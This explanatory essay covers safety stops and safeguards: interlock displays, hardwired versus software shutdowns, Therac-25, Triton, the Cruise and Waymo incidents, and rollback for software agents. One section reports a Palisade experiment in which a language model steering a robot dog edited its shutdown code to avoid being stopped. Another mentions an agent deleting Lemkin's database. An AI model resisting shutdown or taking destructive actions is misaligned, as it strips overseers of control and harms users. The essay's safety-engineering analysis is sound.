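| The light is lit when | Share of time lit | Chance that all ten are engaged when it is lit |
|---|---:|---:|
| All ten are engaged | 90.4% | 100% |
| At least one is engaged | Almost 100% | 90.4% |
| The setting is enabled | 100% | 90.4% |

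A light that means "at least one engaged" goes dark only if all ten protections fail at once. If each has a 0.01 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of that is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. The light would almost never go out, so it would give operators almost no information. The same is true of the light that shows the setting.

Real protections often share a power supply or a computer, so their failures are not independent. A robot with ten protections, each engaged 99% of the time, would be fully protected 99% of the time if all ten always failed together, but only 90% of the time if no two ever failed at once. Shared faults can therefore increase the time a robot is fully protected, but they also make it more likely to lose all its protections at once.

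The "all engaged" light is the most useful of the three, but it doesn't show whether one protection is missing or several. In the independent case, exactly one is missing about 95% of the time the light is off, and two or more are missing for about 37 hours a year. A supervisor would also want to know which one is missing, since a dead horn matters less than a dead laser scanner.

Imperfect sensors add false alarms. Suppose each protection has a sensor like the one in the earlier calculation, which correctly detects a working protection 99% of the time and misses a failed one 5% of the time. If the sensors' errors are independent, the summary light will be lit only 82% of the time, and almost half the time it is dark, every protection will be working. When the light is lit, the chance that something is missing falls from 9.6% to about 0.5%, so it is still informative.

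### Making gaps visible and limiting them

A protection is bypassed when someone deliberately disables it, usually temporarily, for example so that a technician can work on it. Regulatory Guide 1.47, which US nuclear regulators first issued in 1973, recommends that the control room display bypasses automatically, so that operators do not have to rely on paperwork or memory. The display should cover the safety system as a whole, and should also respond when someone disables a supporting system that the safety system needs, such as its power supply.

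The accident at Three Mile Island shows why a display for the whole system is useful. Two valves that should have let emergency water into the steam generators were shut, and the operators did not notice for eight minutes. Each valve had its own indicator light, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and the operators missed the other among the many on the panels.

At Buncefield, a contact that closed only when the lever was horizontal could have driven a similar display. It would have detected a lowered lever whether the lever had fallen by accident or someone had left it down. It would not have revealed other faults, such as a broken magnet, and the contact itself would have needed maintenance. Guide 1.47 limits such maintenance work by recommending automatic display only for bypasses that staff expect to occur more than once a year when the system is needed. Operators can switch on the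 display by hand for other bypasses.

A time limit prevents a temporary bypass from becoming permanent. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, staff at Buncefield knew by the first week of April 2004 that the tank's previous high-level switch was not working, but the depot kept using the tank and did not get a new switch until July. Another busy petrol tank had no such switch for at least nine months.

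When a bypass expires, software can often turn the protection back on automatically. If the protection is broken, the activity has to stop unless somebody approves an extension. In Claude Code, a user who lets a sandboxed command reach a new internet address can approve it for the current session or for all future ones, and in one mode the approval lasts for a single command. Short limits leave fewer forgotten exceptions, but they interrupt people more often, who may then start approving extensions without thinking. An expiry in the middle of a repair could also stop the activity unnecessarily.

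A dashboard can also show "partly protected" as a separate state and list what is missing, for example "9 of 10 on, rear scanner off since 14:10". Staff can then slow the robot down or keep it out of one aisle instead of stopping it. In the example with perfect sensors, this state would appear for an average of 2.3 hours a day, which is often enough for people to stop paying attention to it. Something similar happened at Buncefield, where supervisors relied on the fuel alarms to manage filling and sometimes let the fuel rise past an alarm level because they were short of storage space. A designer can reduce this risk by reserving the partial state for gaps that staff can manage and showing red when an essential protection is missing.

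The strictest remedy is for a system to refuse to start without its protection. Claude Code has a setting that makes it exit if the sandbox is enabled but can't run. Organizations that use this setting lose the tool on computers that can't run the sandbox, including those that run Claude Code directly on Windows. Anthropic therefore suggests applying the setting only to Mac and Linux machines or having Windows users work in a supported environment. A check at startup does not protect against later failures, so a long-running system has to repeat it.

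If the example robot could run only with all ten protections engaged, it would be idle for about 35 days a year. If it could also run with one missing, it would be idle for about a day and a half, but it would spend about 33 days running without one of its protections. Choosing which protections are essential is therefore usually better than setting a minimum number.

An AI service faces the same trade-off when its filter breaks. If the filter is unavailable for 0.1% of a million daily requests, a service that fails open returns 1,000 unfiltered answers, while one that fails closed returns 1,000 error messages. Users are more likely to complain about the error messages, which may push a company towards failing open even where unfiltered answers would do more harm.

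Some operators allow a short time to check an alert before they stop anything. Under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, staff who receive a highest-priority alert about a model's activity are expected to pause it if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The delay avoids some needless pauses, but it would not prevent damage that takes only seconds, such as the deletion of Lemkin's database. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

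## Physical switches and switches read by software

A supervisor who learns that a protection is missing may decide to stop the robot. A hardwired switch does this by physically interrupting the power or signal the robot needs, without relying on a program. A software-mediated switch signals a program, which must then stop the robot.

### The power button on a computer

The power button on an ordinary computer works as both kinds of switch, or nearly so. Most PCs follow ACPI, a standard for how operating systems control a computer's power, maintained by an industry group called the UEFI Forum. Under the group's *ACPI Hardware Specification*, a short press is only a request. It sets a marker in the hardware, and an interrupt alerts the operating system, which then follows its settings, for example by shutting down or going to sleep. Programs get time to save their files, but the press may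 do nothing if the operating system has frozen.

Designs differ in how much must still work for the operating system to detect a press. In one, the operating system can read the marker directly, so it has some chance of detecting the press even after a crash. In another, the operating system must still be able to run a small program, written by the computer's manufacturer, that handles the press.

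If the user holds the power button for more than four seconds, the hardware turns the computer off "unconditionally". In computers with Intel processors, the chipset does this, according to Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage*. The user loses any unsaved work, but a frozen operating system can't block the shutdown.

A circuit in the chipset times the long press of the power button, so it is not strictly a hardwired switch. Intel allows the time to be set from 4 to 14 seconds. The UEFI Forum describes the long press as a backup for computers without a mechanical off button. Unplugging a desktop computer is a hardwired stop, but a laptop would switch to its battery. Still, the long press does not depend on the operating system, and people usually need it because the operating system has failed.

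### From a red button to a motor

On a factory machine, the hardwired path begins with an electrical contact inside the red button. The machine can run only while current flows through this contact, and pressing the button interrupts the current. A cut wire or loose plug also interrupts it, so these faults stop the machine instead of disabling the button.

EAO's *Emergency Stops What Designers Need to Know*, a guide from a switch manufacturer, calls for direct mechanical action, in which the person's push forces the contacts apart. A button that relied on a spring to separate them could fail if the spring broke or the contacts stuck together. The IEC, which sets international standards for electrical equipment, has requirements for both this direct opening and the latch that holds the contacts open. If people have pressed several buttons, the machine can't restart until every one is released.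 This protects a worker inside a long machine who has pressed the nearest button if a colleague releases a different one.

Many stop buttons have two contacts, each with its own wires, so that a single fault does not disable the stop. Both circuits lead to a safety relay, a unit that lets the machine run only while both are closed. AutomationDirect's data sheet *Dold LG5925 Series 2-Channel Emergency Stop and Safety Gates* describes a relay that also detects short circuits between the two circuits, which could otherwise carry current past an open contact.

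Motors often draw more current than such a relay can switch. For currents above 8 amperes, the data sheet shows the relay controlling two contactors, which are heavy switches that electromagnets hold closed. Both contactors are in series in the motor's supply, so either one can cut the power. When someone presses the button, the electromagnets lose current, springs open the contactors, and the motor loses power.

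Heavy currents can weld a contactor shut. If one welds, the other still opens and stops the machine, but if both weld, the stop fails. Each contactor therefore has an extra contact, linked to the main ones, that closes when they open. McMaster-Carr's *Choosing an Electrical Switch* explains that linked contacts of this kind in safety relays cannot both be open or both be closed. If a main contact has welded, the extra contact stays open. The restart circuit runs through the extra contacts, so the machine can't restart until someone has fixed the problem.

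This check works only when the contactors are supposed to open. If a machine runs for months without stopping, a weld can go undetected that whole time. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, meaning a fault that would prevent a stop and stays hidden until a test or a real emergency.

The simplest physical switch circuits contain no software, although some safety relays have small processors. A US crane rule quoted in Machine Design's *Designing E-Stop Switches* defines an emergency stop switch as one that cuts power "independent of the regular operating controls". Leaving out software is one way to achieve that independence.

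### The same button connected to a computer

Suppose the builder of the warehouse robot connects the red button to the robot's computer instead. The signal from the button now passes through five parts, and the robot stops only if all of them work.

| Part | What it does | What the stop now depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Turns the press into a change of voltage | An intact wire, unless the software treats a broken wire as a press |
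| Driver | Turns the voltage into a value that programs can read | A working operating system and a compatible driver |
| Program | Checks the value and issues a stop command | Enough processor time, correct code and nobody having changed it |
| Network | Carries the command to the motor controller | A working connection with room for the message |
| Actuator | Cuts the current to the motor | The motor controller's own software |

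A builder can guard against some of these failures with a watchdog, a separate timer that cuts the power unless the program keeps resetting it. The watchdog would stop the robot if the program crashed, but not if a bug made the program ignore the button while it kept resetting the timer.

### The radiation machine that lost its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) replaced hardware protections with software in the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Only eleven of the machines were in use, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).

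To produce X-rays, the Therac-25 needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as for electron treatment. A turntable moved a metal target and a filter into the beam's path, and without them the strong beam could be lethal. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which prevent an action unless certain conditions hold. Neither relied on the computer. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, left much of this protection to software.

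In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error meant the software could miss a correction during most of that time. It missed hers, so the turntable was set for electrons while the beam was still set for X-rays, yet the screen displayed "beam ready". Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the 180 prescribed.

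The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. The software treated the event as a pause, so she could continue by pressing a single key. She pressed it, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose.

The dose display relied on sensors that can saturate at very high doses, which probably explains the low figure. According to a US Food and Drug Administration memo, the program did not warn operators when this happened. The indicator was therefore state-based, but it failed at very high doses, when it mattered most. The operator had no other evidence, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She was also used to harmless interruptions. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

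The Therac-20 turned out to have the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students used the machine, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited their entries. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error that killed patients on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance. The machines differed in other ways too, but accident reports rarely allow such a close comparison.

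The interlocks also hid the error. AECL reused Therac-20 code in the Therac-25, and that code may have looked safer than it was because the older machine had no record of injuries. In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant recommended checking the turntable's position with a device independent of the computer. AECL did not install one until its 1987 changes, which also included a hardware circuit that halts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation level is unsafe. Leveson and Turner explain that the circuit protects against many hardware failures and software errors, including errors nobody has found yet.

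Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause, and they also criticize AECL's software engineering and its failure to follow up on reports. The lesson about interlocks was not fully learned. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in her retrospective *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

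The Therac-25's software was faulty by accident, but in 2017 attackers deliberately altered the software of a safety system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The malware, known as Triton, targeted the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These computers start a safe shutdown when conditions become dangerous, such as when pressure gets too high. By controlling them, the attackers could have prevented a necessary shutdown.

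Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant automatically shut down into its safe state. The investigation that followed uncovered the attack. The plant was lucky that the malware had bugs, but the controllers' fail-safe response also worked as intended.

*TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how the controllers' three processors run the same logic and vote on each output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This protects well against ordinary faults in a single processor, but voting cannot reveal a harmful change made to all three.

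Each controller also had a physical key switch. In the "RUN" position it was supposed to block changes to the controller's program, and in "PROGRAM" it allowed them. The malware could be installed only with the key in "PROGRAM", according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's team for industrial control systems. Dragos found that the key was in "PROGRAM" while the plant was operating. Turning it to "RUN" would probably have prevented the attack in that form.

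However, Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes a US government report which found that, once the malware was in place, attackers could change the controller whatever the key's position. This suggests that the controller's own software enforced the physical key's setting, so the key was less independent than it looked.

ICS-CERT relayed Schneider Electric's advice to keep controllers in locked cabinets, never to leave them in "PROGRAM", and to display an alarm whenever the key is in that position. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the keys. An alarm wired to a separate contact in the lock would be more trustworthy, because it could work even if someone had altered the controller's software. Schneider Electric addressed the weakness in 2018, but four years later the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

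### The robot dog and its shutdown button

Outsiders altered the safety system at the plant, but in a 2026 experiment an AI system altered the mechanism meant to stop it. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, describes the experiment in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* The group gave a language model control of a robot dog and the task of patrolling a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and could issue movement commands. The researchers placed a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN" in the room, and pressing it would shut the robot down on its next action.

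In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model acted to prevent the shutdown after a person pressed the button in view of the camera, for example by modifying the code that handled shutdowns. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, so the two results are consistent with each other. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

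The experiment alone doesn't establish why the model resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced similar behaviour in an earlier text-based test to confusion about priorities. Whatever the reason, the button relied on software that the model could change, so a person who pressed it could not count on the robot stopping.

Palisade could have protected the button by putting the shutdown code on a separate computer that the model couldn't access. Another option was a relay in the dog's power supply, with a radio receiver because the button was in the room and not on the dog. If the relay needed a regular signal to stay closed, like the chips Nitzberg proposed, the button would be more dependable, but the dog would also stop wherever reception was poor.

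### Where software does better

One weakness of hardwired switches is that a person has to reach the button to use it. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, advises putting an emergency stop button at every operating station, between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, with more along the guards of large machines. A warehouse robot can also drive away from the person who wants to press its button, whereas a supervisor with a dashboard can send a pause command from another building.

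A hardwired stop can also stop more than it needs to. If one circuit powers a whole conveyor line, pressing the button for one jammed box stops every belt. Software can stop the right belt or just slow it down. DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, describes cases where people must work on a moving machine, for example to clear a fault. The motor's controller can then keep the machine below a safe speed, sometimes only while the worker holds down an enabling switch. A switch that only cuts the power can't do this. Another safety function, "safe torque off", prevents the drive from turning the motor.

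A hardwired switch usually cuts power faster than one read by software, which matters when a machine is moving. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 centimetres if a hardwired switch takes 0.05 seconds to cut power, 30 centimetres if a program takes 0.2 seconds to detect the press and pass on the command, and 4.5 metres if the stop has to wait three seconds for a language model's next action. These figures exclude braking distance. Software can sometimes make up for part of its delay by braking the motor instead of letting it coast.

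Software can also find some hidden faults sooner. A safety controller can test its wiring and processors many times a minute, whereas the linked contacts reveal a welded contact only when the machine stops. But these tests find only the faults their designers anticipated. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the Therac-25's software had 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Many hours of testing or use can miss an error that appears only when someone corrects an entry quickly.

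People can tamper with both kinds of switch. Someone with a tool can disable a hardwired stop, but they have to get to the machine, and the change may be visible afterwards. An attacker who reaches software over a network can alter many machines at once. Plants often connect their safety controllers to wider networks despite this risk, because other staff want the data. Dragos describes a firewall that lets data out but blocks changes to the safety program. Engineers then have to go to a particular workstation to make changes, which is a small inconvenience because safety programs should rarely change.

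Many machine builders trust software with emergency stops. According to ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, programmable safety systems are becoming more common. The main standard for machine safety controls covers both electromechanical and programmable designs (IFA, 2017). Rockwell Automation's *Emergency stops for machinery and equipment retrofit with programmable safety relays* describes configurable relays that can meet the standard's highest level, performance level e.

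Unlike the program that read Palisade's button, a certified safety controller has a narrow task, hardware designed to detect its own faults, and outputs that go to a safe state if the processors fail. But certification doesn't cover every mistake an engineer can make in using the controller. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, which documents a ready-made emergency stop program, makes the designer responsible for adding a check for short circuits between the button's two channels. An engineer who overlooked this check could end up with an incomplete emergency stop even though the controller is certified.

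For these reasons, many machines have both kinds of stop. Staff use software for routine and selective stops. If the software fails, they can still use a more independent method, such as holding down a computer's power button.

### What the stopped system can reach

A stop mechanism is therefore better judged by whether the system being stopped can alter or delay any part of the path, or use up resources it needs, than by whether the path contains software. The robot dog's model could alter the code behind its button. A program can delay a stop without changing anything if the press has to wait for the program to finish another task, as with a short press of the power button on a frozen computer. It can also use up processor time, network capacity or battery charge that the stop needs.

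Losing power is harmless if the shutdown path is fail-safe. The contactors in a motor's supply need current to stay closed, so if a robot drains its battery, they open and the robot stops. A flat battery would disable a brake that needs current to engage. Designers can avoid this by using springs to apply the brake and current to release it.

The stop controls on a single machine, such as the warehouse robot, can differ in reliability. If the robot's red button opens two contactors directly, nothing the model writes can keep them closed. The dashboard's pause command is less reliable because it goes through the same fleet software and wireless network as the model's own orders, and a flood of route changes could delay it.

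The laser scanner can also stop the robot, through a safety controller. The controller runs software, but it passes the test if it has its own processor and neither the model nor its harness can change its program. Builders need to repeat the test when permissions change. If an update gave the harness an account on the controller, perhaps so that the model could help diagnose faults, the model might be able to alter the scanner's stop function even though the scanner and its wiring had not changed.

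## What state a stop leaves the system in

Even a stop that nothing can block may leave a machine in a dangerous state. For example, if the red button cuts the warehouse robot's motors on a ramp, the robot will roll downhill unless a brake engages. Designers have to choose the state a stop should lead to and make sure the machine reaches it even when some of its parts have failed.

### Devices that stop a machine by default

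Spring-return valves in industrial plants work on the same principle as the robot's contactors and spring-applied brakes, which stop it when the power fails. Compressed air holds the valve in its working position, and if the pressure fails, a spring opens or closes it, depending on which the designer chose. On a reactor whose contents give off heat, the spring would close the valve that feeds in more chemicals but open the one that supplies cooling water. These designs cover only the faults someone foresaw, and a spring can't move a jammed valve. They also cause spurious stops, because even a brief loss of power or pressure triggers them.

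A dead-man's switch stops a machine unless a person keeps holding it. A train driver holds down a pedal or handle, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. The weight of an unconscious driver's leg can keep a pedal down, so many trains also require the driver to respond to a signal at intervals. People who work close to industrial robots often hold a three-position switch, which allows the robot to move only while the switch is in its middle position. A frightened person may let go or clench their hand, and both stop the robot.

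A watchdog timer does the same for a program. Suppose that the robot's navigation program reads the laser scanner, calculates a speed and commands the motors, and repeats this every 50 milliseconds. The watchdog then works as follows:

1. A separate timer starts counting down from 200 milliseconds.
2. The program sends a reset signal after each round, and the countdown starts again.
3. If the program freezes, no reset arrives and the timer reaches zero.
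4. The timer cuts the current that holds the contactors closed, and the robot brakes.

A shorter countdown would stop a frozen robot sooner, but it would also cause a spurious stop whenever a round took unusually long.

The watchdog does not trip if the resets continue after the navigation has failed. As with a heartbeat, this can happen if a separate background routine sends them. If the navigation freezes with its last speed command still in force, the robot keeps driving. A better program sends the reset only after every task has recorded that it finished its part of the round. Some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, which catches a program stuck in a short loop. Others send the program a number and accept only the reply correctly calculated from it. None of these methods detects a program that finishes every round on time but produces the wrong answer.

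The watchdog timer also needs its own clock, because a fault in a shared clock could stop both the program and the watchdog. Many watchdogs restart the computer instead of cutting the power. Restarting clears the freeze, but the robot must not then resume its previous command, because somebody may have walked up to see what was wrong.

A missing heartbeat can trigger a stop over a network in the same way. If the robot halted after two seconds without a message from the fleet software, it would no longer keep driving during an outage, but a wireless dead spot could strand it in front of a fire exit.

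### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the main standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The motor manufacturer JVL reproduces the definitions in a manual, and they are easy to apply to the warehouse robot.

| Category | Power to the motors | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed immediately | The contactors open and the spring brakes engage |
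| 1 | Kept until the machine has stopped, then removed | The motors slow the robot, then the contactors open |
| 2 | Kept after the machine has stopped | The motors slow the robot, then hold it and its load in place |

A category 1 stop can be safer than a category 0 stop, even in an emergency. A robot that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. If the spring brakes slow the robot by 3 metres per second every second, it stops from 1.5 metres per second within 38 centimetres. But a pallet on smooth steel forks might start to slide at about 2 metres per second every second, so the robot could throw its load forward. A category 1 stop at a third of the braking rate would keep the load in place but take 1.1 metres. The robot therefore needs a category 0 stop if someone is standing 80 centimetres ahead, but a category 1 stop is safer if the person is 3 metres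 ahead. Some escalators also have both a gradual and an immediate stop. Perez describes a "glide stop" that takes up to 60 inches (1.5 metres) for ordinary halts, and an immediate stop for emergencies.

The weakness of a category 1 stop is that it relies on the motors and their controller to brake. The manual page *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes an industrial robot that brakes with its motors and loses power after about one second. If that delay is fixed, the robot still loses power after about one second when the controlled braking fails.

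Category 2 suits short interruptions. The warehouse robot can keep its forks raised and restart quickly, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* specifies that the company's robot arms stay on their planned path during such a stop. But because the motors still have power, a fault could move the machine. The standard therefore requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, as JVL notes. The dashboard's pause leaves the motors powered, so it could not serve as an emergency stop.

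### When cutting the power causes the accident

All three categories are too simple for a chemical plant. A refinery or reactor holds material that may be hot, under pressure or still reacting. Perez explains that cutting power or closing a valve without regard to the material's condition can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the stop was meant to prevent. Operators of a heat-producing reactor might have to stop the feed first, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then release the pressure. The cooling needs a power supply that keeps working during the emergency. Under US law, a court order halting a dangerous operation can't exclude the workers needed to shut the plant down "in a safe and orderly manner".

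Two-legged robots have a similar problem, because they stay upright only while their motors keep correcting their balance. A category 0 stop could drop one onto the person who pressed the button. A report on humanoid robots by the engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when standing still. According to a proposal for a new standard listed by BSI, the British standards body, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots, and those for industrial robots do not address the risks of mobility.

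That proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was listed among ISO projects as a working draft in June 2025, and ISO has since circulated a committee draft for review. The German standards body DIN says work on a European version began in January 2026. The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or shop.

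A humanoid could kneel or sit down before it lost power, which would be a category 1 stop. But this requires a working balance controller and enough battery charge, and the emergency may have begun because one of these failed. Builders can't rule out a fall, so they also need to keep people out of the area where the robot could land.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A driverless car has no single safe state. If it stops in a traffic lane, it may be hit from behind or block an ambulance, so after some collisions it is better to pull over. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, explains that the company's cars pulled over or stayed put depending on what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

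On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise (2024) released an investigation that includes a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The car's front bumper hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
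| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel has turned differently from the others, and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The car should have stayed where it first stopped. But just before the impact, its laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, and the software classified the crash as a side collision. The programmed response to a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept the position. Without the wheel fault, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

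Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a watchdog would have had nothing to detect. The program ran on time and moved the car to what its designers had defined as a safer state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

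Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Waiting would probably have prevented the dragging, though the car would have blocked a lane for a few seconds or minutes. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that, it reported, would have kept the car where it was.

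### The Waymo cars that waited

Cars run by Waymo, another robotaxi company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some uncertain situations they send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

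According to a filing by Waymo (2026) with California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that the city's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later, but this did not clear the cars already standing in the road, and the mayor's texts continued for three hours.

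Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once, although the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but according to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

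A small rise in requests can cause long delays. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car, so suppose its staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 15. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. In practice the growth would slow, since a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then the cars are obstructing each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

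Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car's caution was reasonable on its own, but one event made hundreds of cars need help from the same few people. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake could do the same when emergency crews most need clear roads. The December outage also knocked out mobile networks, and losing those could cut off remote help altogether.

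Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told the city's supervisors that cars in a marked region no longer need to request confirmation at dark traffic lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This keeps the fleet moving by removing a human check from each crossing. Removing that check seems reasonable at a junction, but it would be a poor choice after a collision with a pedestrian.

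### What a stopped agent leaves unfinished

Stopping a software agent can cause problems even though the agent can't fall over or block a road. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn.

Suppose the warehouse agent moves 40 boxes from bay 4 to bay 12 in the stock records. It subtracts 40 from bay 4's entry and then adds 40 to bay 12's. A stop between the two steps leaves 40 boxes missing from the records. Databases prevent this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops halfway, the database discards the unfinished group. But a transaction normally covers only one database, so it can't include an order on a supplier's website.

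Agents also use locks, which reserve a record so that nobody else changes it at the same time. If a stopped agent never releases its lock, other programs may wait indefinitely. A common remedy is to let locks expire after, say, five minutes. But if someone only paused the agent, it may resume after ten minutes and overwrite changes that others have made since. To prevent this, the database can give each lock a higher number than the last and reject any change that carries an old number.

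Partial edits are a familiar problem in programming. An agent that stops after renaming a function in 17 of 30 files leaves a program that probably won't run. If it works on a separate copy and replaces the original only when all 30 files are done, a stop leaves the original intact.

Payments are harder, because a stop can come after the agent has sent a payment request but before the bank replies. The agent's records then don't show whether the money has moved. Repeating the request might pay the supplier twice, and dropping it might leave the bill unpaid. Many payment services let the sender attach a unique number to each request, and they ignore a repeat with the same number.

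The stop categories also suggest three ways to stop an agent. An operator can end the agent's program and revoke its access at once, let it finish the current step first, or pause it with its access intact. Letting it finish the step usually leaves less to clean up, but it also gives the agent more time to act. If the operator suspects that the agent is doing harm, it is better to cut access immediately and repair the records later. For routine stops, ordinary software in the harness should carry out the closing steps within a fixed time limit, so that the stop does not depend on the model's output.

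### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback means returning to it. If the system saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, a stop loses five minutes of work on average and ten at most. The copy must include both the data the agent has changed and the agent's record of its progress. If an operator restores only the agent's record, the agent may repeat actions that already took effect. The harness can reduce this risk by logging each action before it starts and again when it finishes. An operator can then check any action that was logged as started but not as finished.

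Rollback works only on what the operator controls. It can restore a deleted file, as Lemkin was able to restore his database, but it can't recall an email that a customer has read or make a published password secret again. Some actions can only be offset. A refund, for example, returns the money but not the fee or the time. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio, where reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Rollback can also destroy valid data, since restoring a database to its state at noon erases the orders that customers placed at 12:05. It may erase evidence of what the agent did, so investigators need a copy of the damaged state first.

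It therefore helps to put irreversible steps last. An agent that has to send 200 invoices can draft them all, let a person check them, and then send them. A stop during drafting then affects nothing outside the company. Where the steps can't be reordered, the harness can require approval before each irreversible one, or hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so someone can cancel them. Perez, citing a survey of agent security, writes that many agents in use lack transactional safeguards or rollback.

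### Failing open or failing closed

When a safeguard breaks, the designer has to have decided whether the activity should continue without it. That depends roughly on how the expected cost of an injury compares with the cost of stopping. Suppose a robot's laser scanner breaks, a serious injury would cost $1 million, and an idle robot costs $200 an hour. The robot should stop if the chance of a serious injury without the scanner is more than 1 in 5,000 per hour. The risk could easily exceed that in an aisle where people walk, but would probably be lower in a locked area that nobody enters.

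Failing closed makes most sense when the possible harm is irreversible and its probability is hard to estimate. It also protects against sabotage. If an agent's payments go through whenever the approval service is down, an attacker can get a fraudulent payment through by overloading that service. Failures are also easier to notice when a system fails closed. People quickly notice a stopped robot, but a system that has failed open can run unprotected for months. This may happen with the AI filters that let requests through if nobody checks for the error.

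The case for failing open is strongest when the activity itself protects people. An electric lock on a fire exit should release when the power fails, even though a thief could then walk in. Continuing can also be safer when one broken safeguard would stop everything at once. Waymo's confirmation check in effect failed closed when its staff were overloaded, and the stopped cars together caused far more disruption than the same number stopping separately would have. Staff are also tempted to bypass safeguards that often stop work for no good reason, and a permanent bypass is worse than a short period of failing open.

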